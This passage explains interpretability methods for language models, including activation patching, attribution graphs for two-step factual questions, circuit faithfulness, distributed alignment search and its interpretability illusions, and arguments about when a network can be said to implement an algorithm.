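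### Restoring an answer and breaking it

Researchers can also patch in the other direction. Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the original activation was necessary. These tests can give opposite results, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two components, A and B:

| What the answer requires | Restore A in a corrupted run | Damage A in a clean run |
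|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | No effect | The answer breaks |
| Either A or B | The answer returns | No effect |

A researcher who only damaged clean runs would miss both components whenever either one was enough.

"Sufficient" also means less here than usual, because a saved activation includes the results of every earlier layer's computation in the clean run. Restoring the entire residual stream at the last position after the last layer always gives a recovery of 1, since the model computes its scores from those values, so this recovery isn't evidence of how the model found the answer. To test whether the model derived the answer, a researcher has to change the intermediate result before the model has used it.

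### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. To find the activations that represent Texas, they trained a substitute for the model's MLPs. The substitute has 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognizable concept. They then computed an attribution graph, which shows how strongly the features active on a single prompt contribute to one another and to the answer.

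After researchers removed minor features and grouped the rest by meaning, the graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features. The "Texas" features combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also contained a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypassed "Texas".

An attribution graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing Claude's own activations. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude gave an answer that wasn't a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features they had found with the Oakland prompt, Claude answered "Sacramento".

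The prompt still contained the word Dallas, so a model that relied only on an association between Dallas and Austin would have answered "Austin". The change in the model's answer is good evidence that the intermediate result can cause the answer. It doesn't show how much the association contributes without an intervention, because a strong enough intervention toward California could override it.

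It is also hard to know how typical the example is. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried and published the successes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that understanding one graph takes a few hours.

The result also holds in another model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the same question through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the model's own neurons instead of a substitute. They found 257 neurons with large contributions and sorted 23 of them into six groups that matched those in Claude. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name other state capitals. On a set of 50 similar questions, changing the strength of a single neuron in layer 23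 was usually enough to make the model answer with the state instead of its capital. In those cases, the model seems to have identified the state without going on to find its capital.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a larger test on newer models. One of its 50 two-step prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The researchers used the Jacobian lens to find directions in the activations for "spider" and "ant". When they swapped the amounts of activation along these two directions and left everything else unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. When they chose replacements at random from the right category, the answer changed to match in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

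Swapping spider for ant took effect about 17% earlier than swapping 8 for 6, which suggests that the spider swap doesn't change the answer directly through information about the number 8 in the "spider" direction. If it did, both swaps should work in the same layers. The failures are harder to interpret, because a shortcut might have produced those answers, or the direction might have captured only part of the intermediate result.

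The same study found that a model can use a piece of information for one task and ignore it for another. When given a passage in Spanish and asked for a famous author in that language, Sonnet 4.5 named Gabriel García Márquez. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's activations, it named Victor Hugo. When the task was to continue the passage, the same swap had no effect, and the model kept writing in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was decodable in both tasks, so evidence that a model uses an activation applies only to the task tested.

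### Models trained on invented facts

Some researchers study two-step questions by training small models on invented facts. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-layer transformer on many single facts and on two-step questions that used only some of them. The model learned to answer new two-step questions if their second fact had been part of two-step questions in training. Otherwise it failed, even though it knew both facts.

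They then tested whether the model represents a bridge entity the same way regardless of which prompt it comes from. For the Dallas question, this would mean copying the activation for Texas from a prompt about Houston into the prompt about Dallas. If the model has a single representation of Texas, the answer should still be Austin. The answer would also stay the same if the model ignored that activation, so as a control they replaced it with random noise, and accuracy fell.

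Early in training, the replacement usually made the answer wrong. It began to work around when the model began to answer new two-step questions. This suggests that the model learned to reuse an intermediate result only once that result had a consistent form, though something else could have caused both changes.

Zhang and colleagues also explain why the model fails on some facts. When it answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only pass it on. The upper layers therefore never learn to look up the capital of Texas from an internal representation of Texas. Training them to do this with only the single facts greatly improved performance on the questions the model had failed. The same problem may explain why the models in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* couldn't combine two invented facts.

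In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained small models only on single facts, such as a → b and b → c. The models failed when tested on a → c. Patching suggested why: when the researchers took the activation that a model computed for b as an answer and inserted it where b would appear in a question, the model couldn't continue to c. After they added training examples in which the model only had to repeat b, the patch worked and the models could answer two-step questions they had never seen.

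That sounds like derivation, but Lin and colleagues showed that a much simpler model can do the same. It has one layer and gives each word in the question a fixed list of scores, which it adds together:

scores for the question = scores from a + scores from the first relation + scores from the second relation

This model never computes b. A proof for the simplest version of the task shows that the model answers every two-step question correctly with the repetition examples and gets every one wrong without them. Training favours solutions that share structure between facts, so b's association with c carries over to a. This gives the model a shortcut from a to c, even though the two never appeared together in training. Searching the training text for documents that mention both, as in SOCRATES, would not have detected this shortcut.

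An ordinary GPT-2 model lost accuracy at about the same rate as the one-layer model when the researchers increased the number of possible questions about each subject. This is indirect evidence that GPT-2 was using the shortcut too. Settings that favour simpler solutions, such as starting training with smaller parameters, improved accuracy. They also made GPT-2's activation for b as an answer more like its activation for b in a question, as one would expect if the model were starting to work in steps.

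Lin and colleagues looked for the same shortcut in larger pretrained models by giving them prompts with a step missing. For example, a prompt might name a novel and continue "was born in the city of", without mentioning the author. When extra training on single facts enabled a model to answer the full two-step question, the training also made the right city more probable after the incomplete prompt. The model may have linked the novel directly to the city, or it may have filled in the missing author. A direct link alone can't explain the swaps in Claude, where changing the intermediate result changed the answer. Larger models most likely use both direct links and intermediate steps, as the attribution graph for Dallas suggests.

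### Whether the steps happen in order

If a model answers a question one step at a time, Texas should be decodable in an earlier layer than Austin. *Opening the Black Box* describes evidence for this order from back-patching, in which researchers copy an activation from a later layer into an earlier layer of the same model. This gives the model more layers in which to use an intermediate result and corrects some wrong answers. Those errors seem to occur because the model finishes the first step too late.

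Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, dispute that models generally complete the steps in layer order. They used Patchscopes to find the earliest layer at which each entity could be decoded in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, on questions with two to four steps. These are the averages for Llama 3:

| Steps in the question | First bridge entity, at the end of the subject's name | Final answer, at the end of the question |
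|---|---|---|
| Two | Layer 4.6 | Layer 10.1 |
| Three | Layer 4.1 | Layer 4.6 |
| Four | Layer 5.6 | Layer 4.2 |

The bridge entity was decodable before the final answer on two-step questions, but on four-step questions the final answer was decodable before the first bridge entity. GPT-J's averages for four-step questions still followed the expected order, with the first bridge entity at layer 5.4 and the final answer at layer 9.5.

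Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers recall many related facts at once and that attention in later layers selects among them. If so, an early answer is something like a rough guess. This is plausible, since the last few words of a question often suggest a short list of answers.

To test whether the early answer affects the output, they damaged activations in clean runs. In GPT-J, damaging early layers at the end of the question lowered the probability of the right answer more than damage at the subject did. In Llama 3, the same damage had much less effect than damage at the subject, so the early answer seems to matter less in the model with the clearest inversion. The inversion is good evidence against using layer order as a test of derivation on long questions, but it doesn't count against the two-step result for Dallas.

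### Circuits and faithfulness

A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers propose as the part that performs a task. To test one, they disable everything outside it, usually by setting each activation there to its average over many prompts. Arora and colleagues define circuit faithfulness as:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything disabled) ÷ (full model − everything disabled)

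Faithfulness is calculated from average scores over the test prompts, such as the average logit difference. If the full model scores 4, the circuit alone scores 3.2, and the model with everything disabled scores 0, faithfulness is 0.8. Researchers also disable the circuit and keep the rest of the model. If the rest still performs well, the circuit is missing something that can do the task.

Arora and colleagues found circuits of about 200 neurons that did almost perfectly on both tests for sentences such as "The parents are", where the verb has to match the subject. But a circuit can be faithful without deriving anything. If a model answers "Austin" only because it associates the word with Dallas, the components that store this association form a perfectly faithful circuit.

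### Components that compensate for one another

Removing a component can make it look less important than it is, because other components can compensate. When GPT-2 small completes sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", some attention heads copy "Mary" to the answer. If researchers disable one of these heads, backup heads partly replace it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of another model in which such compensation offset about 70% of the loss. At that rate, removing a head that adds 3 to the logit difference would lower that difference by only 0.9.

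*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds the backup heads by disabling the main heads first and then measuring how much more each remaining head matters. Scoring heads by removing them one at a time from the intact model did not separate the eight known backups well from other heads, with an AUC-ROC of 0.60. Disabling the main heads first raised the AUC-ROC to 0.94.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) explains much of this apparent repair differently. Even in an intact model, some heads suppress the answer that others promote. Disabling the heads that promote "Mary" also weakens the heads that suppress it, so the total support for "Mary" changes less than expected even if no backup takes over. Under either explanation, a small drop after removing a component is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

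### Choosing the corrupted prompt

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", in GPT-2 XL. They either replaced the landmark with another or added random noise to the token embeddings of its name. With noise, the MLPs around layer 16 seemed especially important, and the peak effect was two to five times as high as with substitution, which produced no clear peak there. Zhang and Nanda recommend substitution because noise may put the model in a state that no real text would.

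Replacing Dallas with Oakland changes both the state and its capital, so a successful patch could be carrying either one. One solution is to take the activation from a question about the largest city in the state containing Oakland and put it into the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model should then output "Sacramento" if the activation carries California, or "Los Angeles" if it carries the answer to the largest-city question.

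*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a similar test. The researchers swapped France for China in the same way in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered correctly for China each time. Of the 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 worked. Most failures involved concepts that had been only weakly present before the swap.

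### States the model never produces

Patching assumes that the changed activations are ones the model could plausibly have, but often they aren't. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention put networks in states outside their normal range. This can be harmless, but it can also activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. The intervention may then produce the answer the researcher predicted, but through that pathway rather than the one the researcher meant to test.

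This is a concern for the Dallas experiments. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to negative multiples of their original values. Arora and colleagues scaled groups of neurons by factors between -4 and 4. Exchanging spider for ant is gentler because it keeps the original amounts, but doubling the strength of the exchange raised the number of successful swaps from 76 to 101 out of 192.

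Researchers can reduce the risk of a misleading intervention by copying activations from real prompts and checking how far the patched state is from normal ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a way to test whether such checks work by giving a pretrained model extra pathways that have no effect on the test prompts. Any intervention that works through one of these pathways is misleading by construction, so a good check should flag it.

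### Averages over different routes

An average recovery of 0.75 could mean that a patch restores three quarters of the difference on every question. It could also mean that the patch restores all of the difference on three quarters of the questions and none on the rest, because the model answers those in a different way. The results for individual questions are needed to tell these cases apart.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that models rely on different circuits for differently worded versions of the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit identified on one version often didn't explain the model's behaviour on another. The arithmetic variants in that study were an exception, so a change in wording doesn't always produce a new mechanism.

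Two circuits can also look different but do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) criticizes earlier comparisons for not testing whether the differences between circuits affect the model's behaviour, and notes that some comparisons changed the structure of the task along with its wording. How much circuits differ also depends on the level of detail. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components reused a median of 78% to 89% of those components from one input to the next, depending on the method, while circuits made of individual neurons reused about 4% of their neurons.

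The choice of method can affect which components a circuit includes more than the choice of task does. When researchers used two methods to find circuits for the same task, the circuits shared only 23% of the components that appeared in either. When they used one of those methods on two different tasks, the circuits shared 56%.

### Looking only at correct answers

Liu and colleagues measured layer order on questions for which the model got both the full question and every single step right. This ensures that the model knew the facts, but it leaves out the cases where a proposed mechanism is most likely to fail. Suppose a model gets 70% of its answers right and a proposed circuit always gives the correct answer. The circuit will disagree with the model on the other 30%, but a test that includes only the model's correct answers will show perfect agreement.

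*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) recommends scoring correct and incorrect answers separately. On a question the model gets wrong, the circuit has to give the same wrong answer, and a correct answer counts as a disagreement.

Liu and colleagues examined errors in a separate analysis. Llama 3 had learned both facts needed for 1,029 of the two-step questions but got 420 wrong. Across questions of different lengths, the later entities could be decoded less often when the model answered incorrectly. Even in the deeper layers, the right answer was often no easier to decode than the bridge entities.

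## When a network can be said to carry out an algorithm

Showing that an activation affects the answer doesn't show what the model computes with it. To claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm, researchers have to predict the exact answer that each patch should produce. If changes to the network's internal states always have the effects that researchers predict from the algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

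### Moving a sum between two questions

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the test with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose someone proposes that it computes a + b + c in two steps:

1. S = a + b
2. answer = S + c

A network that adds a, b and c might first compute S = a + b and then add c. It might instead add b and c first, or add all three numbers at once. To test whether it computes S, a researcher picks a place in the network that might hold S. They run the network on a source question, 5 + 6 + 1, and save the activation at that place, where S should be 11. Then they run it on a base question, 2 + 3 + 4, and insert the saved activation. In the algorithm, changing S to 11 and leaving c at 4 gives 15, so the network should also answer 15 if it uses S in the same way.

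| What the inserted activation contributes | Answer after the patch |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 9 |
| S | 11 + 4 = 15 |
| The source's whole answer | 12 |
| Only a | 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 |
| Only c | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 |

Neither question has the answer 15, so the network can't produce it by copying one of the two answers. An answer of 12 would count against the proposal, but other pairs of questions would be needed to tell whether the patch had moved the source's whole answer or only a. If each number is between 0 and 9, there are 1,000 questions and a million base-source pairs. Strictly speaking, the network has to give the predicted answer for every pair, and the researcher has to test c in the same way.

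The saved activation may also contain the source's c, which is 1. If the patch gives 15, the network isn't taking c from there.

According to *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), tests like this one check a weaker relation than full causal abstraction because they use only states that actual questions produce. This is not a serious limitation here, since whether a model derives its answers depends on what it does with actual questions.

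### Why the direction has to be learned

Replacing whole neurons works only if the network keeps S in neurons of its own, but one neuron often helps represent several variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs are both true. Each input is 1 for true or 0 for false, and the network has two neurons:

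first neuron = 0.94 × first input − 0.34 × second input

second neuron = 0.34 × first input + 0.94 × second input

The network answers "true" if its two neurons' values add up to more than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are true. Only the second input is true in the base run, and both are true in the source run. Copying the first input from the source run into the base run should therefore change the answer to "true". But copying only the first neuron's value raises the total from 0.60 to 1.54, so the answer stays "false". The first input affects both neurons, in the proportions 0.94 to 0.34. Patching both neurons along that direction raises the total to 1.88, and the answer becomes "true".

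In this network, anyone can work out the direction from the weights. In a language model with thousands of numbers at each position, researchers have to search for it. The same paper introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the direction by training. For a single direction v, with length 1, DAS replaces the base activation with:

new h = h<sub>base</sub> + (v·h<sub>source</sub> − v·h<sub>base</sub>) v

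Here v·h is the component of the activation h along v. The patch replaces the base activation's component along v with the source's and leaves everything orthogonal to v unchanged. If a variable needs several directions, DAS learns a set of orthogonal directions and adds one such term for each.

DAS trains v to make the algorithm's predictions come true:

loss = − Σ log p(answer the algorithm predicts, after the patch)

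The sum runs over many pairs of questions. For the pair above, the loss falls as the patched network gives 15 a higher probability. Training changes v but not the network. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = patches after which the network gives the predicted answer ÷ all patches

Because v is learned, it can overfit its training pairs, so interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is convincing only if it is measured on new pairs.

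### Comparing algorithms that give the same answers

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023, *Interpretability at Scale*) used DAS to test which of four algorithms best describes how Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, judges whether a price falls within a range, such as $1.30 to $8.55. All four algorithms always give the same answers. The first represents whether the price is above the lower limit, and the second also represents whether it is below the upper limit. The third compares the price with the midpoint of the range, and the fourth stores the range as a single item until the end.

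The two algorithms that check limits had an IIA of at least 85%, which was Alpaca's accuracy on the task. The other two peaked at about 72%, compared with about 60% for a random direction. This is good evidence that Alpaca checks the limits rather than following either of the other two algorithms, but an algorithm that nobody proposed might fit just as well.

Even a perfect IIA can be misleading about what an activation contains. In the addition example, patching an activation that held a and b as two separate numbers would also give 15, because the patch would move both, so the network might not have added them yet.

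Geiger and colleagues (2023) studied a version of BERT that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The proposed variable was whether one word implies the other, and transferring its value from one input to another gave the predicted answer every time. But within the directions they had found, the researchers could also transfer the identity of a single word, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of up to 98%. The activation therefore contained the two words. BERT may have worked out the relation between them later, but this activation is no evidence that it had already done so.

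They ran the same check on a small network that compared two pairs of objects and answered "true" if both pairs matched or neither did. DAS found directions for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches" with an IIA of up to 100%, while assigning the variables to separate groups of neurons gave at most 73%. This time, the search for a single object inside the "first pair matches" directions did no better than chance. The network seems to have computed whether the pair matched and stored that result without the objects themselves, as expected of a genuine intermediate result.

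Researchers have since applied DAS to tasks such as reasoning about months and weekdays (*Arithmetic in the Wild*, 2026) and to predicting whether an answer is correct.

### A direction that creates its own effect

DAS looks for any direction that produces the predicted answer, so it may find one that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen.

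Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first differs between questions, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, but a later layer adds it to the logit of one answer, so raising it would make that answer more likely. The base activation is (0, 0) and the source activation is (4, 0).

| What the researcher copies from the source | New activation | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|
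| The whole activation | (4, 0) | 0 |
| The first number | (4, 0) | 0 |
| The second number | (0, 0) | 0 |
| The part along (0.71, 0.71) | (2, 2) | +2 |

The source extends 2.83 along the diagonal direction and the base extends 0, so the patch adds 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71), which is (2, 2). The difference between the questions comes from the first number, and the effect on the answer comes from the second. Makelov and colleagues call the first causally disconnected and the second dormant. In an ordinary run, neither affects which answer the network gives.

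MLPs have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but adds a vector of only 768 numbers to the residual stream. The neurons' activations can therefore vary in at least 2,304 independent directions, three quarters of the total, without changing what the MLP adds.

Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on sentences in which John gives Mary a bottle of milk and the model has to supply her name. They patched activations between versions that introduce the two names in opposite orders. Patching along a direction that DAS found in one MLP reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, measured by logit difference, while patching that MLP's entire activation increased the preference by 8%. When the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. DAS also found a direction in the residual stream that further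 experiments supported, so they didn't reject the method altogether.

### What the dispute is about

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. Their best argument is that removing the disconnected part can make a genuine direction look illusory. They use an example from Makelov and colleagues' paper, a network that turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The third number carries the signal. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, copying the third number changes the output to 5, as it should. But the direction of the third number also has a part that cancels out in the output, and removing that part leaves an output of 1.8. A large drop after this removal is therefore weak evidence that a direction is illusory.

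They also point out that the MLP direction made GPT-2 prefer the other name in only 4.2% of cases, so anyone using IIA would have concluded that DAS had found nothing in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues preferred the logit difference because several components often contribute to an answer, and three components with effects this large could together change it. That is a good reason to measure partial effects, but the MLP result is still a weak example of DAS misleading someone who relies on IIA.

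A third objection is that Makelov and colleagues, in an experiment on facts, trained each direction on a single pair. Such a direction only has to make the model give the source's answer, so it fits a trivial algorithm that always returns that answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

The two groups agree that a patch can have an effect by changing numbers that don't normally vary, but they disagree about whether this reveals anything about the network. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as evidence of latent causal structure. That is reasonable if we want to know what the network can be made to do. But a number that is 0 for both the base and source questions can't explain why the network answered them differently, so this kind of effect isn't evidence that either answer was derived.

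*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer, hypothetical example that doesn't depend on dormant directions. A neuron added to a language model records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman, but has no outgoing connections. Another direction, which the model does use, determines whether it writes "is" or "are". A learned patch can combine the two, so that moving "woman" into a sentence about a man makes the model write "are". The model would then appear to follow a rule that women take plural verbs.

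Sutter and colleagues also found false variables of this kind in trained models, on tasks involving grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They used a version of DAS that allows slightly more flexible linear maps than the usual rotations. With unrestricted non-linear maps, almost any network can match almost any algorithm. They conclude that a correct match under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a variable to be real.

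### When part of an activation does more than the whole

In published results on CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 language tasks, the typical DAS score was two to three times the score for copying the whole activation. DAS copies only part of the activation, so it seems odd that it should have a larger effect than copying all of it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) sets out to explain this.

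Their explanation starts from an approximation that holds for small changes. Let Δ be the source activation minus the base activation, and let w be the gradient, which measures how much the output changes per unit of each number. Then:

effect of copying the whole activation ≈ w·Δ

If Δ is the sum of two parts at right angles, Δ₁ and Δ₂, then w·Δ = w·Δ₁ + w·Δ₂, so the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other moves the output in the opposite direction.

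In the two-number example, the diagonal patch adds 2 to the logit. The rest of the difference between the activations is (2, −2), which subtracts 2, so copying the whole activation has no effect. Now suppose the later layer adds both numbers to the logit. Copying the whole activation then adds 4, but a patch along (0.92, 0.38) adds 4.83, and the rest subtracts 0.83. The extra 0.83 comes from raising the second number, which is the same for both questions, so it doesn't mean that the patch has isolated the variable more cleanly.

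The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between Δ and w. If all the pairs share the same w, up to scale, and θ is the angle between it and the average Δ, then:

largest effect ÷ effect of the whole = ½ (1 + 1 ÷ cos θ)

At 45°, as in the last example, the ratio is 1.21. The median angle just before the output was 79.7° on tasks with two possible answers, which gives a ratio of about 3.3. The usual DAS loss favours such directions because it keeps falling as the predicted answer becomes more probable, even after the patch has moved the output further than the source question would.

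Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first patched the last position after the final layer, where copying the whole activation is equivalent to replacing the question. DAS with its usual loss had a larger effect than copying the whole activation in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model.

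They then trained DAS from the same starting directions with a different loss, the squared difference between the patch's effect and the effect of replacing the question. The typical result was within 3% of its target. Since the models, tasks and starting points were the same, this is strong evidence that the training objective caused most of the excess.

The researchers compared DAS, a learned patch, with copying the whole activation at 18,221 places inside the six smallest models. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. In one example, they paired the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" with a negative one. In a small Qwen model, copying the whole activation at "cherished" in layer 10 moved the output 9% as far as replacing the review would, while DAS moved it 86% as far. Nearly all of DAS's extra effect disappeared when the researchers held the attention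 weights at their original values, so DAS worked mainly by changing how strongly later positions attended to other words.

At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output even though copying the whole activation had no detectable positive effect. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the question. Training DAS to match the effect of replacing the question didn't remove this excess effect inside the network, because a single place usually contributes only part of the effect of replacing the question. Training it to match the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place removed most of the excess.

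Another possible explanation is that copying the whole activation also moves a second feature that counteracts the first. In CausalGym's tests of subject-verb agreement, for example, the source may replace "minister" with "senators", which changes the noun as well as its number. But DAS outperformed copying the whole activation by about as much on pairs that changed only the number.

IIA can also show the excess, as in 555 of the 1,103 cases above, where DAS had a significantly higher IIA than copying the whole activation. But when both methods get every pair right, their IIA is the same even if one pushes the output further.

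Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that CausalGym's released code swapped the token positions of the base and source, which affected the results on 19 tasks. After they corrected the error, directions calculated from average activations did about as well as copying the whole activation, while DAS still did better. This fits their explanation, since only DAS had a training objective that rewarded larger effects. Another published result was less certain. It gave a sentiment direction a score of 109.8%, where copying the whole activation scores 100%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment, they got 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%.

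### Checking a learned effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose that anyone who reports a learned effect should compare it with copying the whole activation at the same place:

1. Measure the effect of the whole activation, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence in the same layer. Use whichever setting gives the larger effect, and report the uncertainty.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, don't count the excess as stronger evidence about that place.
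3. If the whole activation has no clear positive effect but the learned direction does, don't conclude that the network uses that place.

They also recommend repeating the patch with attention held fixed, to test whether the effect depends on changes in attention. The whole check needs at most five patched runs per pair, so there is little practical reason to skip it.

Copying the whole activation is a less suitable reference when the predicted answer differs from the source's own answer. The two were the same in their tests, but in the addition example the source's answer is 12 and the algorithm predicts 15. At the last position, copying the whole activation would give 12, so patching a direction for S would have to produce an answer that copying the whole activation can't. Patching at the second number in the question is one way to avoid this problem. A language model hasn't processed c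 by that point, so if S is already there and the model uses it, copying the whole activation should give 15.

The check also measures only the size of an effect. In the network that turns x into (x, 0, x), a patch along (0.71, 0.71, 0) combines a disconnected number with a dormant one. This patch still changes the output exactly as much as copying the whole activation does, so its ratio is 1 and it would pass the check.

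## Explanations that fit too easily

A proposed algorithm can predict the result of every patch and still be wrong, because a different algorithm might have passed the same tests. Philosophers faced a version of this problem decades ago, when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation.

### Putnam's rock

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object carries out every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and rules for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, illustrates the argument with a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, because outside radiation and gravity keep changing it slightly. So we can label its conditions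 during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A", and those during the other three "B". The rock then goes through ABABABA, just as the automaton does.

Chalmers replies that matching a single run isn't enough. If B follows A in the automaton, the rock has to move from A to B whenever it is in A, including in circumstances that never came up. Putnam's labelling doesn't guarantee that the rock would have reached B if someone had heated it at 12:03. Chalmers also requires that the object would have responded correctly to inputs it never received. The third condition for a derived answer similarly concerns what the model would have done if the question had been different.

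This requirement is easier to meet than it looks. One machine might print 0 whatever number it receives, while another tests whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. Chalmers shows that if the first machine also keeps a record of its inputs and has a dial that stays wherever someone sets it, it technically implements the prime tester's automaton. This is because we can label each record with the state the prime tester would have reached, though we have to do all the prime testing ourselves to assign those labels.

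Chalmers's solution is to describe computations whose states have several parts, and to require that each part correspond to a separate region of the object and that the parts respond correctly in every combination. A false match is still possible in principle, but every part would have to store the history of all the others. With three parts, the object would grow about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times larger in 100 steps. Chalmers thinks that even these impossibly large objects shouldn't count, but leaves open what further condition would exclude them.

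### Matching any network to any algorithm

Neural networks bring the problem back, because they seldom keep each variable in its own neurons. To look for S = a + b in a network that adds three numbers, researchers first choose a map, a reversible function that turns the activations into a new list of numbers, part of which should hold S. Ordinary DAS allows only rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five assumptions:

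1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network does the task correctly.

These are fairly mild. The second, for example, almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding.

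The proof works for much the same reason as the prime-tester trick. Every input leaves different activations, so the activations record the input. Suppose a researcher patches S = 11 from 5 + 6 + 1 into 2 + 3 + 4, so that the algorithm predicts 15. By the third assumption, some activation makes the network print 15, and a complicated enough map can convert the patched numbers into that activation. The map has then done the addition, and the network may never have computed S.

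Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps on a small network that compares two pairs of objects. Their most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% even when the network's weights were random. They also tested Pythia language models on sentences like the one in which John gives Mary a bottle of milk. The proposed algorithm kept track of the order of the names. With a non-linear map, it matched randomly initialized models of every size almost perfectly. It also matched trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task, though less well than before training.

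A network with random weights hasn't learned any algorithm, so a high IIA under these maps is no evidence that a trained network has learned one. However, one algorithm for the pairs task, which stored the first object, stayed at about 50% IIA with every map, perhaps because the maps were still too simple.

### Restricting the map and changing the inputs

The obvious response is to allow only linear maps. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the IIA of a linear map rose roughly as the model learned the task and came close to 100% only at the end of training, as it should in a good test. But this restriction assumes that models store variables linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, mention small recurrent networks that don't, but they knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that needed a non-linear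 map, so linear maps are a reasonable default.

Even linear maps can find variables that the model doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues looked for the carried 1 in Llama 3.1 8B's two-digit addition. Adding 27 and 64 involves a carry, and adding 18 and 11 doesn't, so patching "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change 91 to 81. Rotations couldn't produce this effect reliably, but a slightly more flexible linear map could. When they removed the two dimensions that this map relied on, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%.

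Other parts of the model might have compensated for the loss. But the researchers could also use the same information about carrying to shift answers by amounts other than 10, which a real carry wouldn't be expected to do. This patch therefore isn't evidence that Llama carries when it adds, though it may well do so.

Another response is to test the map on unfamiliar inputs. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, and a map learned from some examples may fail on others. In the Pythia experiments, the learned maps worked on new sentences, but IIA was low when the names in the test sentences hadn't appeared in the map's training. Researchers usually hold back a random part of the data for testing, which would have missed this failure.

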